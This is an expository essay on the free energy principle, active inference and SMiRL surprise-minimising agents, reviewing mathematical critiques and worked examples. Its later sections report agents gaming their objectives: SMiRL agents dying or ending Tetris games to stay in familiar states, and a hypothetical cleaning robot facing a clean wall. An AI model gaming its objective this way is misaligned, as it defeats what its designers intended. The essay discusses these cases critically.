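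Biehl and colleagues mainly targeted the free energy lemma, the claim that internal and active states always change as if moving downhill on free energy. This requires a belief q, determined by the internal states alone, that makes the equations hold. They found systems that have a Markov blanket under both definitions but for which no such belief exists.

Biehl and colleagues also showed that the belief can be badly wrong even where the lemma holds. Friston had argued that the divergence between belief and posterior must be zero because it does not change as the internal states change. But a constant divergence need not be zero, and they gave examples in which it is constant and as large as one likes. The claim that the internal states infer what is happening outside is therefore unjustified.

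In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept some of these observations but deny that any of them refutes the principle. They acknowledge that early versions failed to state that the principle applies only to blankets that arise because few parts of the system influence one another directly, and they give equations for such systems that exclude the counterexamples. They also redefine the belief to depend on the average internal state for a given blanket state, rather than on the current internal state. Biehl and colleagues had already noted this change in other papers and had treated it as a different proposal, outside the scope of their critique. They doubted that the inside could then be said to hold the beliefs, since the blanket alone determines them.

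Friston and colleagues reply that the size of the divergence does not matter as long as it is roughly constant, because the direction of motion depends only on differences in free energy. They are right about the motion, but a constant divergence does not make the belief accurate, and they grant that nothing guarantees the divergence will be constant.

### How much the averages reveal

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the principle's conditions and how much the principle then reveals about their behaviour. They studied linear systems with weak connections and random noise, the simplest systems that can have a loop of sensing and acting without being at equilibrium. The equations for these systems can be solved exactly.

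Very few of these systems met the conditions. Markov blankets appeared only for special combinations of connection strengths. The proof also requires that certain circulating motions, like water swirling round a drain, do not cross between the organism and its surroundings. In the systems Aguilera and colleagues studied, this meant that each part of the loop had to affect its neighbour exactly as strongly as the neighbour affected it. Living things and their surroundings do not affect each other equally in this way. Light from a hawk changes what happens in a bird's eye, but the eye has no comparable effect on the hawk.

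Aguilera and colleagues found a more serious problem in the step from averages to behaviour. The proof describes the average direction of change across all occasions when the blanket is in a given state. The claim that the organism behaves as if it were minimising free energy requires a further assumption, that its most likely state moves in that average direction. They showed that this assumption generally fails, because averaging discards the organism's history. In their first approximation for weak connections, it held only if there was no noise and the agent observed its surroundings without affecting them. In simulations, the predicted path drifted away from the real one even when the noise was very small. In one system with two variables, every path spiralled in towards a resting point, although the averages indicated movement away from it.

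They compare this with the statement that animals, on average, act to maximise their evolutionary fitness. Even if that statement is true, it predicts little about what one animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's past.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, reply that the results are accurate but do not undermine the principle. They trace the faulty assumption to a misleading equation in an earlier paper and deny that the principle depends on it. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or scientists can merely describe them that way. Their reply answers the charge of error, but it does not make the averages more informative about a single animal. Aguilera and colleagues had already considered the weaker, descriptive reading and concluded that it still fails to describe what the system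 does.

Their results don't cover strongly connected and nonlinear systems, such as brains. They expected these systems to fare worse, since more connections create more correlations, but left this for others to test.

### Persisting and minimising

In the two replies, Friston and colleagues give up the claim that whatever persists minimises free energy. They now hold only that a system which settles into a steady state can always be read as performing approximate inference. Such a reading is easy to obtain. Suppose someone keeps shaking a bowl with a pebble in it. The pebble spends most of its time near the middle, so positions there have the lowest surprise, and it rolls back towards them whenever it is thrown up the side. One can say that the pebble avoids surprise, but only because surprise has been defined by where the pebble usually is, and saying so adds nothing to the fact that the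 pebble stays in the bowl.

Friston and colleagues define the organism's generative model in the same way, as the long-run distribution of the states outside and on the blanket. An animal's own expectations can differ from this distribution, as when the bird that was new to the hedge expected berries less often than it would find them. The argument from persistence is about how often things happen to an animal, and does not establish that its brain contains a model of those frequencies or that the animal uses one to choose its actions.

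Philosophers call an argument *transcendental* if it starts from the existence of something and works out what must be true for that thing to be possible. Such an argument can establish only necessary conditions. Staying within a limited range of states may be necessary for organisms, but no particular method of doing so is. A bird could survive by following a few separate reflexes, or by maximising a reward for eating and avoiding hawks. Either way, it would stay within a limited range of states, so we cannot tell from birds' survival whether they minimise surprise or maximise reward.

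### A principle that cannot be false and a theory that can

On the weaker reading, the free energy principle resembles a theorem. If a system meets the principle's conditions, the principle describes it, and an experiment can show only that some system does not meet them. Mathematics of this kind can still be useful. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a general law that covers natural selection, many machine-learning algorithms and Friston's models. He states that the law is not an empirical hypothesis. It starts from the Price equation, which rearranges the definition of a change in an average and so cannot be wrong. The law is useful because it shows that methods from separate fields have the same structure.

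A *process theory* describes how a particular system works, and it can be false. Active inference becomes a process theory when someone specifies the generative model in an animal's brain and how its neurons update beliefs and select actions. The mathematical critiques of the free-energy principle do not refute this kind of theory. Biehl and colleagues exempt models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy. Aguilera and colleagues accept that theories of brain function do not entirely depend on the principle, though they think it provides much of the intellectual and rhetorical support for such theories. Equally, if an active-inference model predicts an animal's choices well, this is evidence for the model but not for the claim that everything which persists minimises free energy.

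A process theory loses its advantage if its holders can adjust the generative model after every failure. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes this objection to a theory of reading, which predicts that people take longer over a word the less probable it is in context. The probabilities come from a language model. The theory fails to predict how much readers slow down at sentences that mislead them, such as "The old man the boats". Researchers can fix this by retraining the language model on the reading times, but the theory then no longer predicts those times. Physicists also have to choose which forces to include when they model a body's motion, but they draw force laws from a small family, fix them in advance and test them on new phenomena.

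A researcher could first record how often rustles come from cats and how often from the wind, and use those frequencies as the bird's model. The theory then predicts how strongly the bird should suspect a cat after each kind of sound. If the bird behaves as though it were certain when the model gives an 80% chance of a cat, that version of the theory is wrong. If the researcher instead chooses the bird's prior beliefs afterwards to fit its behaviour, the result is no more informative than a reward chosen to fit a policy.

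### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Both readings of the principle remain in use. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) presents free-energy minimisation as a physical necessity for any system that persists as something distinct from its surroundings. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) makes only the weaker claim that one can model such a system as if it minimised free energy. The principle's foundations are also incomplete. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the principle's mathematics, a former student of Friston's recalls finding that it was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous underpinnings, although Friston's group had made considerable progress towards them.

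Recent critics have moved from the proofs to the first premise, that an organism stays within a fixed range of states. In her 2025 book *A Drive to Survive*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that organisms are inherently unstable, so a theory about maintaining stability is inadequate to explain them (summarised in MIT Learn's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*, 2026). According to The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, she finds more promise in *constraint closure*, the idea that the parts of an organism channel the processes that rebuild those parts. Blood vessels, for instance, direct the flow of blood and need that flow to stay alive. A pebble does not do this, so constraint closure separates living things from merely durable ones, which the free energy principle does not. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*,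 add that organisms have to lose some of their order, because disorganisation allows them to reorganise in ways that nobody could have listed in advance.

Guénin--Carlut (2026), in *A Tale of Two Principles*, proposes a compromise in this debate. Friston's mathematics requires a fixed list of variables and a fixed law for how they change. A pendulum obeys such a law until friction wears through its string, and then the law fails because it doesn't account for wear. Organisms constantly cause changes like this in themselves by growing new parts and acquiring new ways to act. Guénin--Carlut therefore limits Friston's original principle to what happens while an organism's structure stays the same, and uses a second version, which the physicist Chris Fields developed with Friston and others, to describe how the structure itself changes. This would answer the objection about growth, but the original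 argument from persistence would then apply to an organism only between changes to its structure.

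## Expectations in place of rewards: how active inference specifies a goal

To predict a particular animal's behaviour, active inference has to specify what that animal expects. In reinforcement learning, a hungry bird flies to a hedge because it has learned that the hedge leads to berries, which are rewarding. In active inference, the bird's generative model predicts that it will be eating berries. Until it eats, the prediction is wrong. The bird can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by flying to the hedge and making it true.

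The bird's response depends on the *precision* of its expectation, a measure of how little deviation the expectation allows (formally, one divided by the variance). If it expects berries only vaguely, it accepts what its senses report and changes its mind, but if its expectation is precise, it acts to get the berries. Friston and colleagues had their Lorenz agent expect its own motion with a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so it could not treat standing still as chance variation.

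### The car that has to back away from its goal

The standard demonstration of a goal specified as an expectation is the simulated car in the same 2009 paper. The car starts in a valley and has to park high on the right-hand hill. Its engine cannot overcome gravity where the slope is steepest, so an agent that always tried to get closer to its goal would never leave the valley. The car first has to reverse up the opposite slope, then gain momentum on the way down.

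A reinforcement learner solves this problem by learning that a position high on the wrong hill has a high value, because a good return follows from it. Friston and colleagues used a desired distribution over the car's states instead of values. This distribution was a bell curve centred on the parking place and zero speed. They then built a training world with extra forces that depended on the car's position and speed. They adjusted these forces by numerical search until the car's long-run distribution of states was as close as possible to the desired one, as measured by KL divergence. In this world the car ended up at the parking place wherever it started, backing away first if necessary.

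The agent spent 16 short trials in the training world with its own action switched off. In each trial, a random push threw the car out of its parking place and the extra forces brought it back. Using information about the pushes and slightly noisy readings of its position and speed, the agent learned to predict how its position and speed would change. Friston and colleagues had given it equations of the right form, so it only had to learn the numbers in them. By the end, the equations roughly matched the forces of the training world.

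For the test, the experimenters removed the extra forces, stopped the agent from learning and let it act. The agent still expected the forces to carry it up the left-hand slope and then across to its parking place. When they did not, it used the engine to cancel the difference between the motion it predicted and the motion it sensed. The car reversed, gathered speed and climbed the hill. At the top, the agent kept applying a small force to stop the car sliding back down, as it would have done without the extra forces.

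An unexpected push, like a strong wind, hardly changed the car's path. During training, the agent had expected pushes and attributed some of its motion to them. It expected none in the test, so it treated the push's effect as an error and responded with an action that mirrored the force in the opposite direction.

Friston and colleagues also lowered the precision of the agent's expectations in stages. At first, the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed before climbing. As precision fell further, it kept swinging about the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped resisting gravity. They compare this decline with the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease, based on the hypothesis that dopamine encodes precision.

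### What the experimenters supplied

This agent pursues a goal even though no reward or value appears in the equations that govern it. But the experimenters chose the parking place and searched for the forces that led to it. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the desired distribution encodes an implicit cost function, and that a critic could say they did all the hard work in building the training world. They reply that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent", and that the agent never has to optimise a policy.

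This reply is correct about the agent, but it limits what the experiment can show about learning. A reinforcement learner in the same valley receives only a signal that marks the parking place, and has to discover the backward run by trial and error. The active-inference agent had 16 demonstrations in a world with the solution built in, so its speed cannot be compared with the reinforcement learner's. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) describe the earlier study as supervised learning. They say that finding good behaviour is harder when the agent has only a function that labels states as attractive or costly.

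Friston and colleagues also stopped the agent from learning, which matters because its expectation was false in the ordinary valley. If it had kept learning, it might have corrected the expectation and so lost its goal. Or its own driving might have kept confirming the expectation by making it come true. Friston and colleagues say it would be interesting to see the agent adapt, but they did not try it.

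A second version of the car, in *What is value*, needed no training world because the agent already knew how the car moved. The experimenters gave it one belief about the future, that it would be parked on the hill at the last of 16 steps. It could occupy 1,024 states (32 positions at 32 speeds) and push with five strengths. At each step it worked backwards from the final state to the states that could have led there, inferring its own future actions along the way. It then took the action it believed it was most likely to take. Again the car backed away before climbing. The experimenters had specified only the destination, much as they would with a reward, and the agent worked out the route.

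Expectations can also specify movements that have no destination, such as the Lorenz agent's endless loops. *What is value* presents this as an advantage, because an agent that always moves towards states of higher value cannot go round in a circle. The value would have to rise throughout the loop and still end up where it started. Walking and handwriting both contain circular movements. This is a good objection to the idea that agents always move towards higher value, but a weaker one to reward in general, since a reward for every clockwise step would keep an agent circling.

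### Is value a circular explanation?

Friston and his co-authors also argue in *What is value* that explanations based on value are circular, because optimal behaviour is defined as behaviour that maximises value, and value is defined as the quantity that optimal behaviour maximises. If our only evidence that a bird values berries is that it eats them, saying that it values them doesn't explain why it eats them. They add that it would be difficult to write down a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper.

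They propose instead that the value of an observation is the logarithm of its probability under the animal's model, which is the negative of surprise. Statisticians call the probability a model gives to the data the model's *evidence*, so on this proposal value is log evidence.

*What is value* attributes these expectations to a hierarchy of processes that work on different timescales. Perception revises an animal's beliefs within moments, learning revises its model over a lifetime, and natural selection revises the kind of model its species has. Each level supplies the expectations that constrain the faster level below. Friston and his co-authors compare natural selection to a statistician who tests several models against the data and keeps the one with the most evidence.

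The charge of circularity is fair when researchers infer value only from the behaviour they want to explain, but not when they measure value separately. For example, they can find out how hard a rat will work for sugar water in one task and use the result to predict its choices in another. The same charge applies to explanations based on expectations unless something other than the bird's eating shows what the bird expects.

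An animal's history could provide this independent evidence. Friston and colleagues claim that rewards are just sensory states that an animal visits frequently, so a researcher could work out what an animal finds rewarding from a record of its past. This seems wrong as a general rule. A bird that has been hungry all winter still eats when it finds food, and a rat that has learned to predict shocks from a warning light still escapes them if it can. To explain these cases, active inference needs expectations of being fed and unhurt that no amount of experience can overturn, and evolution is the obvious source for them.

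That is plausible, but a reward theorist can say the same. Natural selection may have given birds a taste for sugar because ancestors that liked ripe fruit left more offspring. Selection also does not favour whichever model best predicts an animal's observations. Salmon swim upriver to spawn and die because ancestors that did so left surviving offspring, and this explanation is the same whether we describe the salmon as expecting to spawn or as finding it rewarding.

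Friston and Ao also defend evolved expectations by arguing that surprise does not have to be learned because it defines the agent, just as being in water is part of being a fish. But if returning to water is part of the definition of a fish, the definition cannot also explain why the fish returns. The appeal to evolution is therefore still circular. To avoid this circularity, both theories need evidence about the conditions in which a species evolved and what helped it to reproduce there. Active inference does have the advantage of measuring perception, learning and preference on a single scale, log probability.

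### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Free energy is a score for an observation that the agent has already made. To choose between plans, the agent has to score observations that it might make later, and for this active inference uses *expected free energy*. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, give a definition that in simplified notation reads

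G(plan) = D( Q(o|plan) ‖ P\*(o) ) + Σ Q(s|plan) H[ P(o|s) ]

The agent prefers plans with a low G. Q(o|plan) is the distribution of outcomes that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. P\*(o) is its *prior preferences*, the distribution of outcomes that it expects in advance and acts to bring about. The first term, *risk*, is the KL divergence between these two distributions. The second term, *ambiguity*, is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation even if it knew the hidden state. The full definition also subtracts a term for *novelty*, which favours plans that would teach the agent about unknown parts of its model.

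Suppose a bird has prior preferences of 0.9 for berries and 0.1 for none, and can visit one of two hedges. The old hedge is always in the same condition, and the bird knows that a visit yields berries 70% of the time, by chance. The new hedge is either full, with a probability of 0.6, or bare, and one visit will show which.

| Plan | Chance of berries | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
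| Old hedge | 70% | 0.154 | 0.611 | 0.765 |
| New hedge | 60% | 0.311 | 0 | 0.311 |

The old hedge has the lower risk because its 70% is closer to the preferred 90%. But its ambiguity is high, because knowing the hedge's condition does not tell the bird whether a particular visit will yield berries. The new hedge has no ambiguity, so its total is lower. If the bird chooses in the usual way, with probabilities proportional to e^(−G), it picks the new hedge 61% of the time.

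Rearranging the formula shows why the bird is willing to accept a smaller chance of berries:

G(plan) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

The expected log preference is the average of ln P\*(o) over the outcomes that the agent predicts. Information gain is how far an observation will move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. On the first term alone the old hedge is better, at 0.765 against 0.984, since lower scores are better. But the bird will learn nothing about the old hedge's condition by visiting it, so its score stays at 0.765. A visit to the new hedge will provide 0.673 nats of information, which lowers its score to 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311. The new hedge is therefore better overall, because the score counts information as well as food.

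### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that this curiosity does not follow from minimising free energy, although supporters of active inference often say it does. Despite its name, expected free energy is not simply the free energy an agent expects to have in the future. They construct what they consider the natural extension of free energy to future observations, and find that it discourages exploration.

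If the bird forms correct beliefs after its visit, free energy equals surprise. The average free energy of what it will observe, measured against its preferred distribution, is then 0.765 for the old hedge and 0.984 for the new one, so a bird that minimised this average would go to the old hedge. Expected free energy reverses the choice because it subtracts the information gain. A large change of belief raises ordinary free energy, through the complexity term, but lowers expected free energy. The desire for information is therefore an addition to the theory and needs its own justification.

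Attempts to justify expected free energy have had partial success. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examines four formulas for it from the literature. All four can be derived in one mathematical setting, but nobody has justified the definition they start from. In another setting the starting definition has been justified, but only two of the formulas can be derived from it.

The first setting also restricts what an agent can prefer, because its preferences must be compatible with its model of how hidden states produce observations. If a bird believes that even the best hedge yields berries on only 70% of visits, it cannot consistently prefer to find berries on 90% of visits, because no mixture of hedges could yield them that often.

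de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, does derive planning by expected free energy from the minimisation of ordinary free energy. The derivation works because de Vries first adds two "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which favour informative plans and states. This is a legitimate way to build a curious agent, but it puts the curiosity into the assumptions. Friston and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that the form of expected free energy comes from a newer version of the free energy principle. According to *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, the unification proposed on that basis applies to the special case of systems without random fluctuations.

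If Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley are right, active inference can still describe how animals explore, but its explanation is much like that of reinforcement learning with an added bonus for information. Its supporters could then no longer claim that it derives both hunger and curiosity from one principle.

### Expecting and wanting

People often expect what they don't want. A dental patient may be sure that the drill will hurt and wish that it wouldn't. Philosophers describe the difference between beliefs and desires as one of *direction of fit*. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match it gives the person a reason to change the world. If all mental states are predictions, it is not obvious where this difference comes from.

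Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press raised this problem in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020). They argue that theories in which the brain only reduces the mismatch between expectation and reality leave important parts of behaviour unexplained because they have no separate place for desires. The philosopher Colin Klein had argued in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that purely predictive theories cannot account for motivation. He accepted that the free energy principle might avoid this difficulty, but only as an idealised model that is not literally true of real creatures.

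Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He distinguishes explicit predictions, which a brain computes and corrects, from implicit ones, which an observer can read into almost any control system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees contains no forecast, though an observer could say it predicts a temperature of 20 degrees. Similarly, an animal can evolve to seek food without its brain computing a prediction that it will be well fed.

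The philosopher Andy Clark defends the predictive view in *Beyond Desire?* (2020). He accepts that the view has no separate basic category of desires, but argues that predictions can play different roles. Some change quickly to fit the evidence, while others last longer and guide what a person does, and these work as desires.

Clark's reply fits the later mathematics of active inference better than it fits the car of 2009. The car had one model, which was both its forecast and its goal, so it could not forecast failure while having success as its goal. Contrary evidence could not change that goal because the experimenters had switched off the car's learning. Agents that use expected free energy have two distributions, one for their forecast and one for their preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes the gap between them as the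 contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent. The patient can give pain a probability of 0.95 in the forecast and 0.05 in the preferences. The risk is then 2.65 nats, and a plan that includes an anaesthetic would reduce it.

Active inference can therefore represent the difference between expecting and wanting. The preference distribution has the mathematical form of a belief but functions as a desire. It doesn't forecast anything, need not match how often things happen, and in most models does not change with the evidence. The objection therefore succeeds against the theory's central idea, that wanting something is simply expecting it, but not against the models themselves.

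### Specifying preferences for artificial agents

De Vries argues that engineers can get a preference distribution right more easily than a reward function. The designer of a reinforcement learner has to write a reward function that produces the desired behaviour in every condition the machine will meet, which is notoriously difficult. The machine also has no principled way to resolve uncertainty about whether its reward is correct, because the reward is outside its inference process. In active inference, preferences are part of the agent's model, so the agent can in principle learn and revise them like the rest of the model.

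Torresan and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that specifying preferences effectively amounts to designing a reward function. They note that designers usually have to fix the preferences in advance because these agents generally cannot learn what they should do. They tested four kinds of preference in agents that had to cross a grid of nine tiles from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each agent considered all 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reached the goal. A *hard* preference put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a *soft* one also spread it over nearby tiles. Some agents also received *goal shaping*, a different target for each step along one route.

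All ten agents with hard preferences and goal shaping reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without goal shaping, success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, after which at least 60% of the agents reached the goal in most episodes. But the unshaped agents learned more about the grid and found all six routes, while the shaped agents kept to the one they had been given. Reward designers face the same trade-off when they add intermediate rewards to guide a learner.

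Success fell partly because the risk term can penalise an agent more for being certain it will be on a wrong tile than for not knowing where it will be. Suppose the preferences give the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. If the agent is certain that it will be on a wrong tile, the risk for that step is 4.605 nats. If it has no idea where it will be, the risk is only 1.906, because a flat distribution is closer to the preferences than a peak in the wrong place. A correct route passes through three wrong tiles before it reaches the goal, for a total of 13.9 nats, while four steps of complete ignorance total 7.6. The agent may therefore rate a plan it has hardly tried above one that it knows will work. This unintended effect encourages exploration, but it would be hazardous in a machine that could do damage.

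An agent whose target is to find berries on 90% of visits may still try to find them on every visit, so a target distribution is not necessarily safer than a reward. A plan that yields berries on 90% of visits by pure chance has no risk but an ambiguity of 0.325. A plan that is certain to yield berries has a risk of 0.105 and no ambiguity, so the agent prefers it. The agent keeps to 90% only if the less reliable plan provides enough information to make up the difference.

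Preferences can also go wrong in some of the same ways as rewards. If a cleaning robot prefers its camera to show a clean surface, it can satisfy the preference by facing a clean wall. Letting the robot learn its preferences helps only if it learns them from a suitable source. A robot that learned to prefer whatever it encountered most often would come to prefer dirt if it worked in dirty rooms. If it learned from people's approval, the designer would have to specify what counts as approval, which is again the problem of designing a reward.

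There is still little evidence that active inference makes better machines. De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons and describes the case for using it in engineering as largely unvalidated, since most of the claimed advantages have appeared only in small experiments. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues write in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) that the approach had not produced major practical gains in reinforcement learning, and that earlier attempts had mostly rediscovered known methods of exploration.

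Akgül and colleagues' own agent does better. It combines active inference with a form of reinforcement learning that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average. They compared it with other learners on 19 simulated control tasks. On the seven tasks with soft-bodied robots, each repeated ten times, its average rank for learning speed was 1.5 out of 4, compared with 2.0 for the same program without the active-inference component.

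Akgül and colleagues construct the agent's desired distribution from the return, making a sequence of states more probable the more reward it brings, so this improvement does not come from replacing reward with expectation. Larger active-inference agents often do something similar, treating the reward as an observation that the agent prefers. Active inference contributes a compact internal description of the world here, which groups similar states together. In a simpler test, in which the agent had to reach a distant state, it clearly outperformed its rivals when the world had a hidden structure that such a description could capture. Without such structure, it did about as well as ordinary distributional reinforcement learning.

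## Order as the goal: agents that learn to keep their world stable

A designer or natural selection must supply the outcomes that an active-inference agent expects. Another approach bases expectations on the agent's own recent experience, so the agent prefers whatever it has seen often. If its environment keeps putting it in new situations, keeping things familiar can take a lot of skill.

The idea that living things struggle to maintain order is older than the free energy principle. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that an organism avoids decay by drawing order from its surroundings. In *SMiRL* (2019), Berseth, Geng and colleagues cite Schrödinger and ask whether a motive to preserve order could teach an artificial agent useful behaviour without being given a task. But Schrödinger was writing about how matter is arranged in the body, while Berseth and colleagues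 measure how much the agent's states vary. By their measure, a bird shut in a box has a very orderly life even if it is starving.

### How SMiRL works

SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. The agent learns over many episodes, such as rounds of a game, and in each one it does the following:

1. It fits a probability distribution to the states it has seen so far in the episode.
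2. It acts, and scores the new state by the logarithm of its probability under that distribution, so a familiar state gets a high score.
3. It adds the numbers that define the distribution, and the number of steps so far, to the description of the state that its policy receives.
4. It trains the policy to maximise the total score, using a standard reinforcement learning method.

The distribution starts afresh in each episode, but the policy carries over.

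The score is negative surprise. Average surprise is an upper bound on the entropy of the agent's states, so an agent that reduces its surprise also lowers that bound.

The third step is necessary because the same state can be familiar in one episode and new in another. If the policy received only the state, its score would depend on a past it had no information about. A few numbers summarising that past are enough to make the score Markov, just as the bird that had to sing at every other stop needed only to remember its last action.

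Berseth and colleagues used a Tetris board of 4 by 10 squares and pieces made of three squares. The agent's distribution gives each of the 40 squares a probability of being full, equal to the share of earlier boards on which it was full. The surprise of a board is the sum of the surprise from each square, which is high if the square is full after being empty on most earlier boards, or the reverse. New pieces keep filling squares, but completed rows disappear, so an agent can keep its boards similar by completing rows.

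### Accepting surprise now to have less later

Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. Building it exposes the robot to unfamiliar states, but the view from inside hardly changes afterwards.

Suppose a bird can see one of five things: four kinds of weather or the inside of a hollow tree. It estimates the probability of each from the number of times it has seen it, plus one, so that nothing has a probability of zero. Suppose also that each kind of weather comes up once every four hours, so after four hours outside the bird has seen each kind once. Each kind of weather then has a probability of 2/9 and a surprise of 1.504 nats, while the inside of the tree has a probability of 1/9 and a surprise of 2.197 nats.

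| Hours from now | Total surprise if it stays outside | Total surprise if it enters the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 4.82 | 5.11 |
| 4 | 6.61 | 6.20 |
| 8 | 12.90 | 9.46 |

Each hour in the tree makes the next one less surprising, so by the fourth hour the tree is the better choice. A bird that considered only the next hour would never enter the tree.

Berseth and colleagues tested this kind of patience in a simulated haunted house. Enemies chase the agent through hallways that lead to a safe room, which the enemies cannot enter. The doors along the way change position each episode, so searching for them raises surprise at first. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. When the researchers added a bonus for going to places the agent had rarely visited, it learned to search for the doors. Its surprise was then higher early in the episode and much lower later.

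The novelty bonus is compatible with the preference for familiar states because the agent judges novelty against all its training, but surprise only against the current episode. It can therefore explore to find where its world is most orderly. But the preference for order did not produce the exploration in this experiment, and the researchers had to add it.

### Tetris, Doom and the edge of a cliff

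Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND, and with an agent trained on the true objective of each game. In Tetris, that agent received a reward of −1 when it stacked the pieces too high and 0 otherwise.

After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played Tetris almost perfectly, without losing, and matched the agent trained on the true objective. This may be partly because SMiRL receives an informative score at every step, while the other agent learns something only when it loses. The novelty-seeking agents got worse with training because they made more and more unusual patterns instead of clearing blocks.

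In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. SMiRL learned to dodge them, because an explosion changes the screen abruptly. The novelty seekers again got worse over time.

The humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a plane. In one task, it starts at the edge of a cliff in a random pose, moving forward at 1 metre per second. With SMiRL, it learned to brace against the ground and stop at the edge, because falling would put it in unfamiliar poses. In a second task, it learned to stay on a pedestal while the experimenters threw boxes at it. Over 12 training runs, SMiRL reduced falls in both tasks, while novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off. On a treadmill, the humanoid learned to jump forward with SMiRL, but it did not learn to walk well until the researchers added a novelty bonus.

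### Agents that learned to lose

The researchers had to change the games to get these results. In Doom, SMiRL agents learned to die as soon as they could, because death returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents quickly piled the pieces into a single tower, which ended the game while the boards still looked alike. The agents had to learn to clear rows only after the researchers changed the rules so that a loss emptied the board but the episode continued.

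The agents' cost function stayed the same through these changes, yet they sought defeat under one set of rules and avoided it under the other. They protected themselves only when harm led to disorder. This limits the claim that order is enough, since the experimenters set the rules that linked harm to disorder. The choice of rules mattered less for the humanoid, which still learned to avoid falling from the cliff and the pedestal when episodes had a fixed length.

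Real animals also face this problem, even though they cannot start again, because an animal's surprises end when it dies. A theory that adds up surprise over a lifetime therefore needs an explanation of why a short, quiet life is not better than a long, eventful one.

### Stable and unstable worlds

Berseth and colleagues call an environment *stable* if the agent can get far from where it started only by acting in a coordinated way. In an *unstable* environment, things happen to the agent whatever it does. They chose unstable test environments, arguing that the real world is unstable too.

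The stability of a world can be measured by comparing the entropy produced by three agents: SMiRL, the novelty seeker RND and an agent that acts at random. In an unstable world, the random agent produces about as much entropy as RND, while SMiRL can produce much less. In a stable world, the random agent produces little more entropy than SMiRL, and only RND can produce much more. The *relative entropy gap* subtracts the random agent's entropy from that of each of the other two agents and adds the results. A negative total indicates an unstable world.

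| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Relative entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (defending a line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival (Atari) | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games, because most lack a clear negative gap. If little happens until the agent acts, the easiest way to keep the world orderly is to do nothing. Their own examples are more mixed, since three of the six Atari games they list have a negative gap. In Assault, the SMiRL agent hid on the left of the screen but was good at shooting ships. SMiRL removed more entropy in Gravitar than in Tetris, but Gravitar's gap is positive because the novelty seeker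 added even more.

The gap shows whether there is disorder for an agent to remove, but not whether removing it would help the agent win.

### What the designer still decides

SMiRL has no list of preferred outcomes, but the designer decides what counts as a state. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that this choice strongly influences behaviour, since an agent can be surprised only by what its state includes. A fire in the room would not surprise a robot that registers only the angles of its joints. A learned description of the state can help. When the researchers trained a neural network to compress the states and measured surprise on the compressed version, the agent learned faster in one Doom scenario, on the cliff and on the treadmill.

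A designer can also reintroduce goals by filling the agent's record before the episode begins. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its pieces to resemble one. The starting record then plays much the same role as prior preferences in active inference.

Other work on surprise minimisation builds in expectations of this kind from the start. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, simulate animals that move in groups. Each animal expects its distance from its neighbours to return to a set value, so it moves closer when they are too far away and further off when they are too close. The groups stay together, circle or travel in one direction, although nobody gave the individuals rules for doing so. But the set distance is in the model from the beginning, so these simulations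 only show what surprise minimisation can do with a built-in preference.

### Keeping order out of sight

SMiRL assumes the agent can observe everything that matters. If it sees only its immediate surroundings, it can avoid surprise by looking away, which is one form of the dark-room objection. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a world with two rooms, one empty and one containing moving particles. The agent could stop a particle permanently by tagging it. The SMiRL agent, which minimised the surprise of its observations, often hid in the empty room.

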